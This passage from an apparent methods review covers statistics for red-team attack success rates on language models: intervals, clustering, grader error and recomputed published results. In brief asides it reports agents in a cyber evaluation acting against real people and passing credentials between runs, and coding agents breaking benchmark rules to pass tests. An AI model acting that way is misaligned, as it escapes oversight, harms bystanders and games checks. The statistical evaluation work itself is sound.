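Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions of true rates, including Beta(20, 100), which has a mean of 16.7% and practically never produces a rate below 5%. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, simulating 3,000 data sets for each. The 95% case mirrors an attack success rate of 5%, the lowest they tested. The mismatch between the prior and the true rates made some Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but this effect shrank as the samples grew.

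*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also reported worst-case coverage, which is more useful for a safety claim. The simulations used twelve fixed rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100. Coverage for the Wilson interval averaged 95.3%, with a minimum of 90.8%. Coverage for the bootstrap interval, which shrinks to a single point when there are no successes, averaged 82.5%, with a minimum of 16.6%.

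### Are the priors arbitrary?

A common objection to Bayesian intervals is that the analyst chooses the prior. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they use a uniform prior so that the benchmark results, rather than opinions about the model, determine the interval. They accept that a more informative prior could give shorter intervals, but only if the analyst knew how true rates were distributed. They also note that when they tested mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval.

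That reply is reasonable for a benchmark on which scores range widely. With few successes, though, no prior is neutral. A uniform prior puts 95% of its probability on attack success rates above 5%, which is a strong assumption about a well-defended model. After thirty failures it gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 9.2%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 6.2%. The uniform prior errs in the safer direction, and its limit is exactly the Clopper-Pearson limit for 31 failures. It is also easy to do better than the Wald interval when the Wald limit is zero.

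### The effective number of trials

Suppose a red team tries each of six prompts five times. If some prompts work much better than others, the result of one attempt at a prompt helps to predict the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts at the same prompt, and *m* the number of attempts per prompt. Adding up the variances and covariances of all *n* trials gives

$$\text{Var}(X)=np(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

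The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective number of trials. With five attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so thirty trials are equivalent to ten independent ones. If all thirty attempts fail, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 25.9%, compared with 9.5% if the trials were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. If a tenth of prompts succeed half the time and the rest never do, the correlation is 0.47. Kaur notes that in one of the four flagged cases in the Claude 2 model card, about half of the sampled responses were affected, far above the rate for typical prompts. When prompts share a template, a correlation of only 0.1 within groups of 25 gives a design effect of 3.4.

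The next table shows what happens when a team divides thirty trials among fewer prompts and the correlation is 0.5.

| Design | Effective trials | Upper limit if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, once each | 30 | 9.5% |
| 15 prompts, twice each | 20 | 13.9% |
| 10 prompts, 3 times each | 15 | 18.1% |
| 6 prompts, 5 times each | 10 | 25.9% |
| 3 prompts, 10 times each | 5.5 | 42.3% |

New prompts therefore add more information than repeats. With six prompts and this correlation, the effective number of trials cannot exceed twelve, however often the team repeats the prompts.

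If the groups differ in size, *m* is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of trials, which gives large groups more weight. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) gives an example with 141 successful attacks from nine configurations of an AI agent. The average group has 15.7 attacks, but the formula gives 26.3 because four groups have 28 or more. The outcome was whether a detector could observe the agent reading the poisoned memory, and it was the same for every attack within a configuration. The correlation was therefore 1, and the 141 attacks carried only about as much information as five independent trials. The target upper limit, set in advance, was 20%, but the design had too few configurations to reach it.

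The design effect applies when the six prompts represent a larger population, but not when the evaluator cares only about those six. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites an example from repeated tests of code generation in which the ordinary binomial interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

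### Clustered standard errors

The calculations above assume a known correlation, but an evaluator usually has to estimate it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which measure directly how much the groups differ. If group *c* has $m_c$ trials and $x_c$ successes, the clustered standard error of the success rate is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c(x_c-m_c\hat p)^2}.$$

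On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. This implies that the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the ordinary one.

Those tests have hundreds of groups and thousands of correct answers, whereas six prompts with one or two successes give the method very little data. One success in thirty trials gives a clustered standard error of 3.0 percentage points, slightly below the ordinary 3.3, whatever the true correlation is. Two successes give 6.1 points if they come from the same prompt and 3.8 if they come from different prompts. With no successes, both standard errors are zero.

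Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated groups of questions. In small samples, the confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should, both with and without the adjustment for clustering.

Anglin simulated groups of texts by the same person, which raise the same problem as repeated attempts at one prompt. The classifier was correct 90% of the time on average, and its correctness had a correlation of about 0.11 between texts by the same person. With 5 to 50 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the grouping had only about 65% coverage. The design effect was about 4.2, so the interval should have been about twice as wide. A normal interval of half the proper width has 66% coverage, which is close to the simulated result.

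Anglin's best formulas put the effective number of trials into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval, after a further correction for the small number of groups. The correction multiplies the effective number by

$$\left(\frac{z}{t}\right)^2,$$

where *t* is the corresponding quantile of Student's *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval had 93.0% coverage without this correction and 94.7% with it. A bootstrap that resampled people and then their texts, with one invented success and one invented failure, also reached 94.7%. Resampling people but keeping all their texts gave 91.7%. For six prompts, the factor is 0.58, so ten effective trials become about six.

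The simulation corresponds to an attack success rate of 10%. Twenty people with 30 texts each would produce about 60 errors, enough to estimate the correlation. A red team with one success cannot estimate it, so it has to assume a value, preferably a high one, or take one from earlier tests.

### Beta-binomial intervals

Kaur objects to putting an effective number of trials into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. The design effect corrects the variance, but when no trials succeed, the limit depends on the probability of that outcome, which the variance alone does not determine. Kaur suggests reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit together with one from a beta-binomial model.

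In the beta-binomial model, each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and its attempts are independent given that rate. If the distribution is Beta(α, β), the correlation is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. With a correlation of 0.5 and mean *p*, the probability that all thirty attempts fail is

$$\left[(1-p)\left(1-\tfrac p2\right)\left(1-\tfrac p3\right)\left(1-\tfrac p4\right)\left(1-\tfrac p5\right)\right]^6.$$

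Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 20.4%, lower than the 25.9% from the effective number of trials. But the 20.4% assumes a Beta distribution. If some prompts never work and the others all share one rate, the same correlation gives a limit of 24.7%. The effective number of trials was conservative in both cases, and the ordinary limit of 9.5% was less than half the proper one.

Bowyer and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model in their simulations of grouped questions. They gave the average rate a uniform prior and $\alpha+\beta$ a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.60. This model was the only method with the right coverage at all sample sizes. Here too, they simulated the data from the priors that the method assumed. Their later checks changed the distribution of average rates but kept the distribution of correlations.

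For thirty failures on six prompts, their model gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 25% by direct calculation. This limit is sensible, but it depends heavily on the prior for the correlation, because the data provide little information about the correlation.

The beta-binomial model can fail badly on real data if another of its assumptions is wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used it to estimate how often language-model judges accept wrong answers, based on repeated judgements. The intervals contained the reference rate in 19 of 21 settings on the easier of two data sets, but in only 12 of 21 on the harder one. Seven of those nine misses came from settings where the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, a possibility the model excluded.

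### Four successes against none

Suppose four of thirty attacks succeed against model A and none of thirty against model B, with all sixty trials independent. The observed difference is 13.3 percentage points. The Wald interval for a difference is

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}},$$

which gives 1.2 to 25.5 points. It excludes zero, so by this method model B is safer. But model B's term under the square root is zero, so its results add nothing to the width.

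Fisher's exact test asks how the four successes would fall if the models were equally vulnerable. All four would then belong to model A with probability

$$\binom{30}{4}\Big/\binom{60}{4}=5.6\%.$$

The opposite result, with all four against model B, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, is 0.11. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

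Robert Newcombe's hybrid interval of 1998 lies between these two methods. It replaces the estimated standard errors with the distances from each estimate to its Wilson limits. If $l_A$ is the lower Wilson limit for model A and $u_B$ the upper one for model B, the lower end is

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}.$$

Model B now contributes 11.4 points of uncertainty instead of none, and the interval runs from −0.6 to 29.7 points.

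For a Bayesian comparison, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions and take the difference within each pair. The central 95% interval of these differences excludes zero if the probability that model A has the higher rate is above 97.5%. The following results are direct calculations.

| Method | 4 in 30 against 0 in 30 | Finds a difference? |
|---|---|---|
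| Wald | 1.2 to 25.5 points | Yes |
| Newcombe | −0.6 to 29.7 points | No |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 97.4% probability that A's rate is higher | No |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | 98.7% probability that A's rate is higher | Yes |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.11 | No |

The two Bayesian analyses disagree only because of their priors, so the objection that priors are arbitrary is serious here. Patricia Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test can also be read as a Bayesian analysis. Its one-sided p-value is the probability that model B has the higher rate, calculated with priors that favour that conclusion as much as possible. These priors amount to adding one failure to model A's results and one success to model B's. For these data, the probability is 5.6%, the same as the one-sided p-value.

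### The faults of each comparison

Fisher's test is far too conservative when successful attacks are rare. If both models have a true success rate of 5%, thirty trials on each will produce a significant difference only 0.15% of the time, instead of the permitted 5%. At a true rate of 10%, the figure is 0.9%. If no attacks succeed against one model, at least six must succeed against the other for the difference to be significant. If the true rates were 20% and 5%, the test would detect the difference in only 24% of comparisons.

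The Wald interval produces fewer false differences between two rates than its performance on single rates might suggest. It wrongly excludes zero 2.8% of the time when both true rates are 5%, and 5.5% of the time when both are 10%. The skewness of the two estimates largely cancels when the rates and sample sizes are equal.

The Wald interval for the difference does worse when the models' true rates differ. If model A has a true rate of 10% and model B has a true rate of zero, the interval is the same as the Wald interval for model A alone. Its coverage is 80.9%, and nearly all its misses understate the difference. When no attack succeeds against either model, the interval is the single point zero, as if the models were known to be identical. This happens in 30% of comparisons if both true rates are 2%.

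Bowyer and colleagues also studied the odds ratio, the odds of success for one model divided by the odds for the other. Intervals based on Fisher's test had infinite width in 6.5% of their simulations with thirty trials. Infinite widths are far more common when successes are rare, because the interval has no upper limit whenever the model in the denominator has no successes.

In their simulations, Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage for both the difference and the odds ratio, but Wald intervals for the difference had far too low coverage in small samples. These simulations again drew both true rates uniformly from 0 to 1, and the lowest fixed rates in their further checks correspond to attack success rates of 5%, 8% and 13%. Newcombe's interval is a reasonable default for rare successes, because it still reflects uncertainty when no attacks succeed and requires no prior. Bowyer and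 colleagues object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries.

### Using the same prompts for both models

When both models are tested on the same prompts, an evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise if the same prompts tend to be hard for both. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third, without extra trials.

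McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models' results differ, and treats each one as a fair coin toss. If the four successes against model A came from prompts that failed against model B, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The mid-P version gives 0.063. Pairing doesn't help much here because model B has no successes to match. The exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six differing prompts, even if all the successes on them are against the same model.

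Arawjo recommends Douglas Bonett and Robert Price's interval, which is a Wald interval calculated after adding one prompt of each differing kind. For the four differing prompts, it runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage never fell below 90%. May and Johnson's interval was shorter, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

Arawjo's results conflict with those of Bowyer and colleagues, who found that a Bayesian model of paired results clearly outperformed the other methods in small samples. Arawjo found that the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than this model, whose performance worsened beyond about 125 prompts. The two studies tested the methods under different conditions. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over rates and correlations drawn from their own priors, while Arawjo included fixed, very lopsided cases, such as one model succeeding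 on 9% of prompts where the other failed, while the reverse almost never happened. These resemble a comparison between a weak model and a well-defended one.

Comparisons can also have grouped trials. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compared an insecure healthcare agent with a redesigned one by running 20 attack scenarios on five models, which gave 100 trials of each kind of attack per design. The paper acknowledges that replayed scenarios are not fully independent, so besides McNemar's test it used a sign test to compare how many of the five models each scenario succeeded against under each design. The sign test treats each scenario as one observation, so it remains valid however strongly the five models' results are correlated.

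Detecting a difference between two rare rates takes many more trials than setting an upper limit on one of them. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one. With 520 prompts per model, the chance of detecting this fall is 22.6%. For a single model, 299 independent failed attacks are enough to support the claim that its rate is below 1%.

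## Evidence from red-team results on real models

Published red-team results rarely meet all the assumptions of the binomial model. Success rates differ widely between prompts, separate runs occasionally affect one another, and graders make enough mistakes to obscure a true success rate of 1%. These problems often matter more than the choice of confidence interval, but that choice still changes some conclusions drawn from 100 trials or fewer.

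### Whether real attacks share one success rate

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests of hijacking attacks on AI agents. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, attacks aimed at five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt and 80% of the time with 25 attempts. About a fifth of the attacks therefore failed all 25 times, whereas fewer than one in a billion would have done so if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success.

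Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same unevenness. VentureBeat reported that one kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with extra safeguards. If every scenario had the same 17.8% success rate per attempt, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain. The article doesn't give the number of test scenarios, but the smallest number that produces both 78.6% (11 successes) and 57.1% (8 successes) is 14. If there were only 14, the exact 95% intervals would be 49% to 95% without the safeguards and 29% to 82% with them.

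Repeated runs against one unchanging target come closer to the binomial model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four language models each attacked the same system 100 times. Gemini Flash-Lite achieved one goal in 92 runs and another in 32. The Wilson interval for the second goal, 24% to 42%, applies only to the model's success rate in further runs against that system.

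Runs that each start afresh aren't necessarily independent. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how agents in different runs used a shared online repository to leave one another instructions and login details. A success in one run could therefore make success in another more likely, and the 122 samples in that evaluation may have provided less information than 122 independent trials.

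### Random verdicts and 5,000 prompt-seed pairs

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, studied how much the success rate of the same attack changes when the random choices differ. They started because an attack worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although its method had a reported success rate of 80%. Ten attempts are weak evidence of a discrepancy, since the exact 95% interval for 5 in 10 is 19% to 81%. The 80% was also measured across many prompts on a different model, rather than by repeating one prompt.

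Researchers tested four attack methods on five open models, with five random seeds each, and used two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. The judge's temperature, a setting that controls its randomness, had the largest effect. At zero, a prompt that received one harmful verdict always received ten. At a temperature of 1, success rates were 15 to 54 percentage points lower, and one method's rate for ten harmful verdicts in a row fell from 86% to 32%. In the standard setup, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. Changing the seed usually changed success rates by at most 20 points, but in one case by 50.

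One harmful verdict and ten in a row are different events with different probabilities, so a gap between their rates does not by itself show that single-verdict success rates are biased upward, as Monteuuis and colleagues conclude they are. If every response had a 98% chance of a harmful verdict, ten independent verdicts would all be harmful only 82% of the time, yet the single-verdict rate would still correctly estimate the 98% chance. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes many false alarms but also some real successes. If the judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, that response would pass all ten checks only 35% of the time.

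Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove randomness from the model under test. The researchers sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting, and the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku and 58.5% for Sonnet.

The Wilson intervals in their appendix treat 5,000 trials (1,000 prompts with five seeds each) as independent. If the results of two seeds for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 trials would be equivalent to 1,667 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Counting every trial separately is safer if the claim is only about those 1,000 prompts.

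The sample size itself is also uncertain. The main text refers to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", which would give 50 pairs instead of 5,000. Nearly all the reported percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 pairs because each would count for two percentage points. For an observed rate of 80%, the Wilson interval is 79% to 81% with 5,000 independent trials and 67% to 89% with 50. With 50 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, it is 56% to 93%.

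### Comparing rates that measure different things

Suppose one attack method succeeds on 65% of harmful requests and another on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these percentages are evidence about which method is better only if they measure comparable quantities accurately. To define those quantities, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests matters, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

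The main example is a published comparison in which one method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising, whereas the other generated only one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. The comparison therefore can't show whether the first method was more effective or just had more attempts.

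Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best method reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks work no better than repeating the original request.

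Success rates can also mislead when the requests aren't clearly harmful, because answering them doesn't show that a model is unsafe. The supposedly harmful requests in that earlier study included ordinary questions about dating apps and subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two.

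The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the target. When CAISI and AISI developed new attacks specifically for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on held-out tasks was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Both figures can be correct for the attacks tested, but neither is the attack success rate against the model under all attacks.

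A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of trials, but not for a poorly chosen quantity or a biased measurement. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. With 30 attempts on each system, a typical 95% Wald interval for the difference would run from −11 to 39 points, and the evaluator would probably not claim a difference. With 1,000 attempts on each, it would run from about 10 to 18 points, and the evaluator would be more confident in the false conclusion that the systems differ.

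### How grading errors change the observed rate

A grader's sensitivity, *Se*, is the probability that it marks a real success as a success. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the probability that it marks a real failure as a failure. If the true attack success rate is *p*, real successes contribute $Se\,p$ to the observed rate and wrongly marked failures contribute $(1-Sp)(1-p)$. The expected observed rate is therefore

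$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p).$$

For a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%,

$$q=0.9\times0.01+0.03\times0.99=3.9\%.$$

About 77% of the trials marked as successes were actually failures. Specificity matters most because there are 99 failures that could be misjudged for every real success. Even if no attack ever worked, thirty trials would produce at least one marked success 60% of the time.

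Grading errors don't always make a model look worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction at a true rate of

$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}.$$

For the grader in this example, that is 23%. Below it, wrongly marked failures outnumber missed successes, and above it the reverse is true.

### Graders checked against people

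*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with the majority verdicts of three people on 596 responses. One grader was a classifier trained for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the others were small general-purpose language models. The paper reports sensitivity and precision, the share of responses marked as successes that really were. The false-positive rates in the table ($1-Sp$) are derived from those figures and imply that 270 of the responses were harmful. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for *q*.

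| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate if true rate is 1% | Observed rate if true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 16.8% | 57% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 13.1% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B's estimate would be almost right at a true rate of 1%, but only by coincidence, since most of the successes it marked would be wrong. These models are small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger graders may do much better. When Gao changed the responses in ways that left the harmful content intact, the three general-purpose models reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct harmful verdicts, and the classifier reversed 3.4%.

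*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under several kinds of attack. It tested four automated judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and they were often little better than chance. But another automated judge had already marked every response as harmful, so the harmless ones were all cases that one judge had misclassified and others might well misclassify too. The result shows that responses marked as successful attacks need checking, but it does not show that these judges perform near chance on ordinary refusals.

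The paper also reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 marked responses were harmful and calls this 78%, but it is 22%. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper reports fewer responses at higher harm scores.

False positives accumulate when an attacker tries repeatedly and the evaluator counts the attack as successful if the judge marks any response as harmful. A judge with 97% specificity and independent errors would mark at least one of 100 harmless responses as harmful 95% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before they corrected for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

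### Correcting for the grader

Gao recommends multiplying the observed success rate by the grader's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. This works only if the precision was measured on data with a similar true success rate. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% when almost half the responses were harmful. At a true rate of 1%, the expected observed rate is 16.8%, and multiplying it by 83.5% gives 14.0%, which is still 14 times the true rate. The classifier's precision at that true rate would be about 6%. The method also ignores successes that the grader missed.

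Solving the formula for *q* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language-model graders. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, one marked success in thirty trials gives a corrected rate of 0.4%, and two give 4.2%. No marked successes give −3.4%, which evaluators usually replace with zero.

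The correction requires a grader that does better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). Even then, it becomes unstable when its denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, the denominator is about 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 19-point error in the corrected rate.

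Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues add their uncertainty to that of the trials. If human labels cover $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

When successes are rare, the precision of the corrected rate depends far more on the labels for failures than on those for successes. Suppose people have labelled 100 failures and the estimated specificity is 97%. Even with unlimited trials, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, almost twice a true rate of 1%. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take about 6,000 labelled failures.

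Lee and colleagues calculate their interval by adding a few artificial successes and failures to each estimate, as in the Agresti-Coull method. If the grader marks one success in thirty trials, and there are 100 labelled failures and 50 labelled successes, the interval runs from 0% to 17.4%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a perfect grader has an upper limit of 17.2%, so at this sample size the small number of trials still causes most of the uncertainty.

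A typical check of a grader reveals little about its specificity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, the grader correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative cases, which gives an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below that estimate. But the exact 95% interval for three errors in 94 is 0.7% to 9.0%. An observed rate of 5% could correct to anything between zero and 5%, depending on where the false-positive rate lies in that interval.

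Prediction-powered inference, another family of corrections, starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the rest. Lee and colleagues found that such methods can be biased if the labelled responses differ from those in the evaluation. They show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if only the proportion of successes differs, but it still requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both samples. Schwinn and colleagues' work suggests that these vary between attacks and target models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each attack and target model.

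With only a few marked successes, a simpler approach is to have people check them all. That removes false positives, so the rate of confirmed successes is $Se\,p$, and dividing its upper limit by the sensitivity gives an upper limit for *p*. If no confirmed success remains in thirty trials, the one-sided 95% limit is 9.5% with a perfect grader and 10.6% with a sensitivity of 90%. With the 17% sensitivity of Qwen2.5-7B it is 55%. An evaluator who uses such a grader can say very little from thirty apparent failures.

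### Published counts with recomputed intervals

Five sets of results from 2025 and 2026 show how much the choice of interval matters in practice.

AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview and a newer version of the model ten times each on a simulated company network. In a Cisco test reported by SecurityWeek, an automated attack tried 50 harmful requests on each model. It succeeded on all 50 with DeepSeek's model and on 13 (26%) with OpenAI's o1, while the other models' rates ranged from 36% to 96%. The article gives no confidence intervals.

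Gao tested whether attacks could make the HarmBench classifier reverse correct verdicts. A guided search succeeded in 1 of 15 cases, and a stronger attack succeeded in 21 of 30 (reported 95% interval: 54% to 86%).

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested several attack methods on 100 cases per model. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best method succeeded in 85 cases (Wilson interval 76.7% to 90.7%), and competing methods succeeded in 84 and 81.

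*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) reports how often coding agents passed a test by breaking its rules. Estimating this rate poses the same statistical problem as estimating an attack success rate, although the violations were not attacks. Each comparison used only tasks that every model in it had passed. On one benchmark, the reported rates correspond to one violation in 67 tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and three in 67 for Opus 5. On another, GPT-6 Astra had none in 96. The paper gives Wilson intervals.

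All the intervals in the table are direct calculations at the 95% level.

| Result | Count | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| OpenAI o1 | 13 of 50 | 14% to 38% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 40% |
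| Classifier, guided search | 1 of 15 | −6% to 19% | 1% to 30% | 0.2% to 32% |
| Classifier, stronger attack | 21 of 30 | 54% to 86% | 52% to 83% | 51% to 85% |
| Best method on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 of 100 | 78% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 76% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 67 | −1.4% to 4.4% | 0.3% to 8.0% | 0.04% to 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 67 | −0.5% to 9.4% | 1.5% to 12.4% | 0.9% to 12.5% |
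| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.8% | 0% to 3.8% |

AISI's first result proves that Claude Mythos Preview can complete the attack, since one completion would be enough to prove it. The two results don't establish that the newer version is better, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37.

Cisco's finding that DeepSeek's model was much more vulnerable than o1 holds under every method, but the ranking of the two most vulnerable models does not. A rate of 96% is 48 successes in 50, so if both models faced the same requests, they differed on only two, which gives an exact p-value of 0.5. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened its safeguards, but comparing success rates can't identify the cause.

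Gao's interval for the stronger attack matches the Wald interval, and the conclusion also holds with a Clopper-Pearson interval. The attack can reverse many of the classifier's verdicts, probably more than half in similar cases. Gao also describes the classifier as resisting changes found by guided search, with "at most 6.7%" of verdicts reversed, but this is only 1 reversal in 15, and the true rate could be as high as 32%. The 3.4% rate for fixed changes is much better evidence of resistance because it is based on about 263 responses.

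Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, attack success rates of 85% and 84% are too close to show which method is better, and the paper advises caution. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 20,000 separate trials per method. The paper also reports leads of 44 to 61 points against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 trials per method, the margin of error for a difference is at most 14 points, so those leads are far too large to be due to chance.

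Luo and colleagues say that violations increase with newer releases on the benchmark with 67 tasks. For the Claude models, violations rose from one to three, which is too small an increase to support this. At most four tasks can have had different outcomes, so the exact paired p-value is at least 0.5. For OpenAI's models on the same benchmark, violations rose from one to ten in 78 tasks, a significant increase with a p-value between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on whether any task had violations by both models.

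GPT-6 Astra had no recorded violations, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to 3.8% if the grader missed none. In the paper's check of the grader, it matched the human verdict in all 31 cases on which two people had agreed. By direct calculation, that result is consistent with a grader error rate of up to 9.2%. It also excludes the cases on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder to grade.

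Much larger tests suggest that readers should be wary when a small test finds no successful attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, in which participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The average was about 19,000 attempts per model. If attempts were independent, that many would produce at least one success about 85% of the time even at a success rate of one in 10,000.

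### NIST's recommendations and current practice

NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) concerns benchmarks, but its advice also applies to red teaming. It recommends that evaluators state whether a result is for a fixed set of questions or a wider population, choose a statistical model to match, and disclose that model's assumptions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, two AI models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so the distinction can change a conclusion.

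For the wider population, NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of success are the sum of a term for the AI model and a term for question difficulty, which varies at random. When the assumptions hold, this method gives narrower confidence intervals than a simple average. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST tested 22 language models and found two tasks with an average score of about 83%. Results on one task were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions, than results on the other.

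A red team could use the same method to separate weak prompts from random variation, but not with only one success or none.

Wilson intervals are common in recent papers. *AgentCIScope* (2026) uses them for information leaks in 936 tasks, and *SIR* (2026) uses them for attacks on 50 cases. *SIR* calls its intervals "nominal" and judges differences by paired comparisons rather than by interval overlap. *Cortex* combines Wilson intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole cases. *MemForm* (2026) uses the percentile bootstrap.

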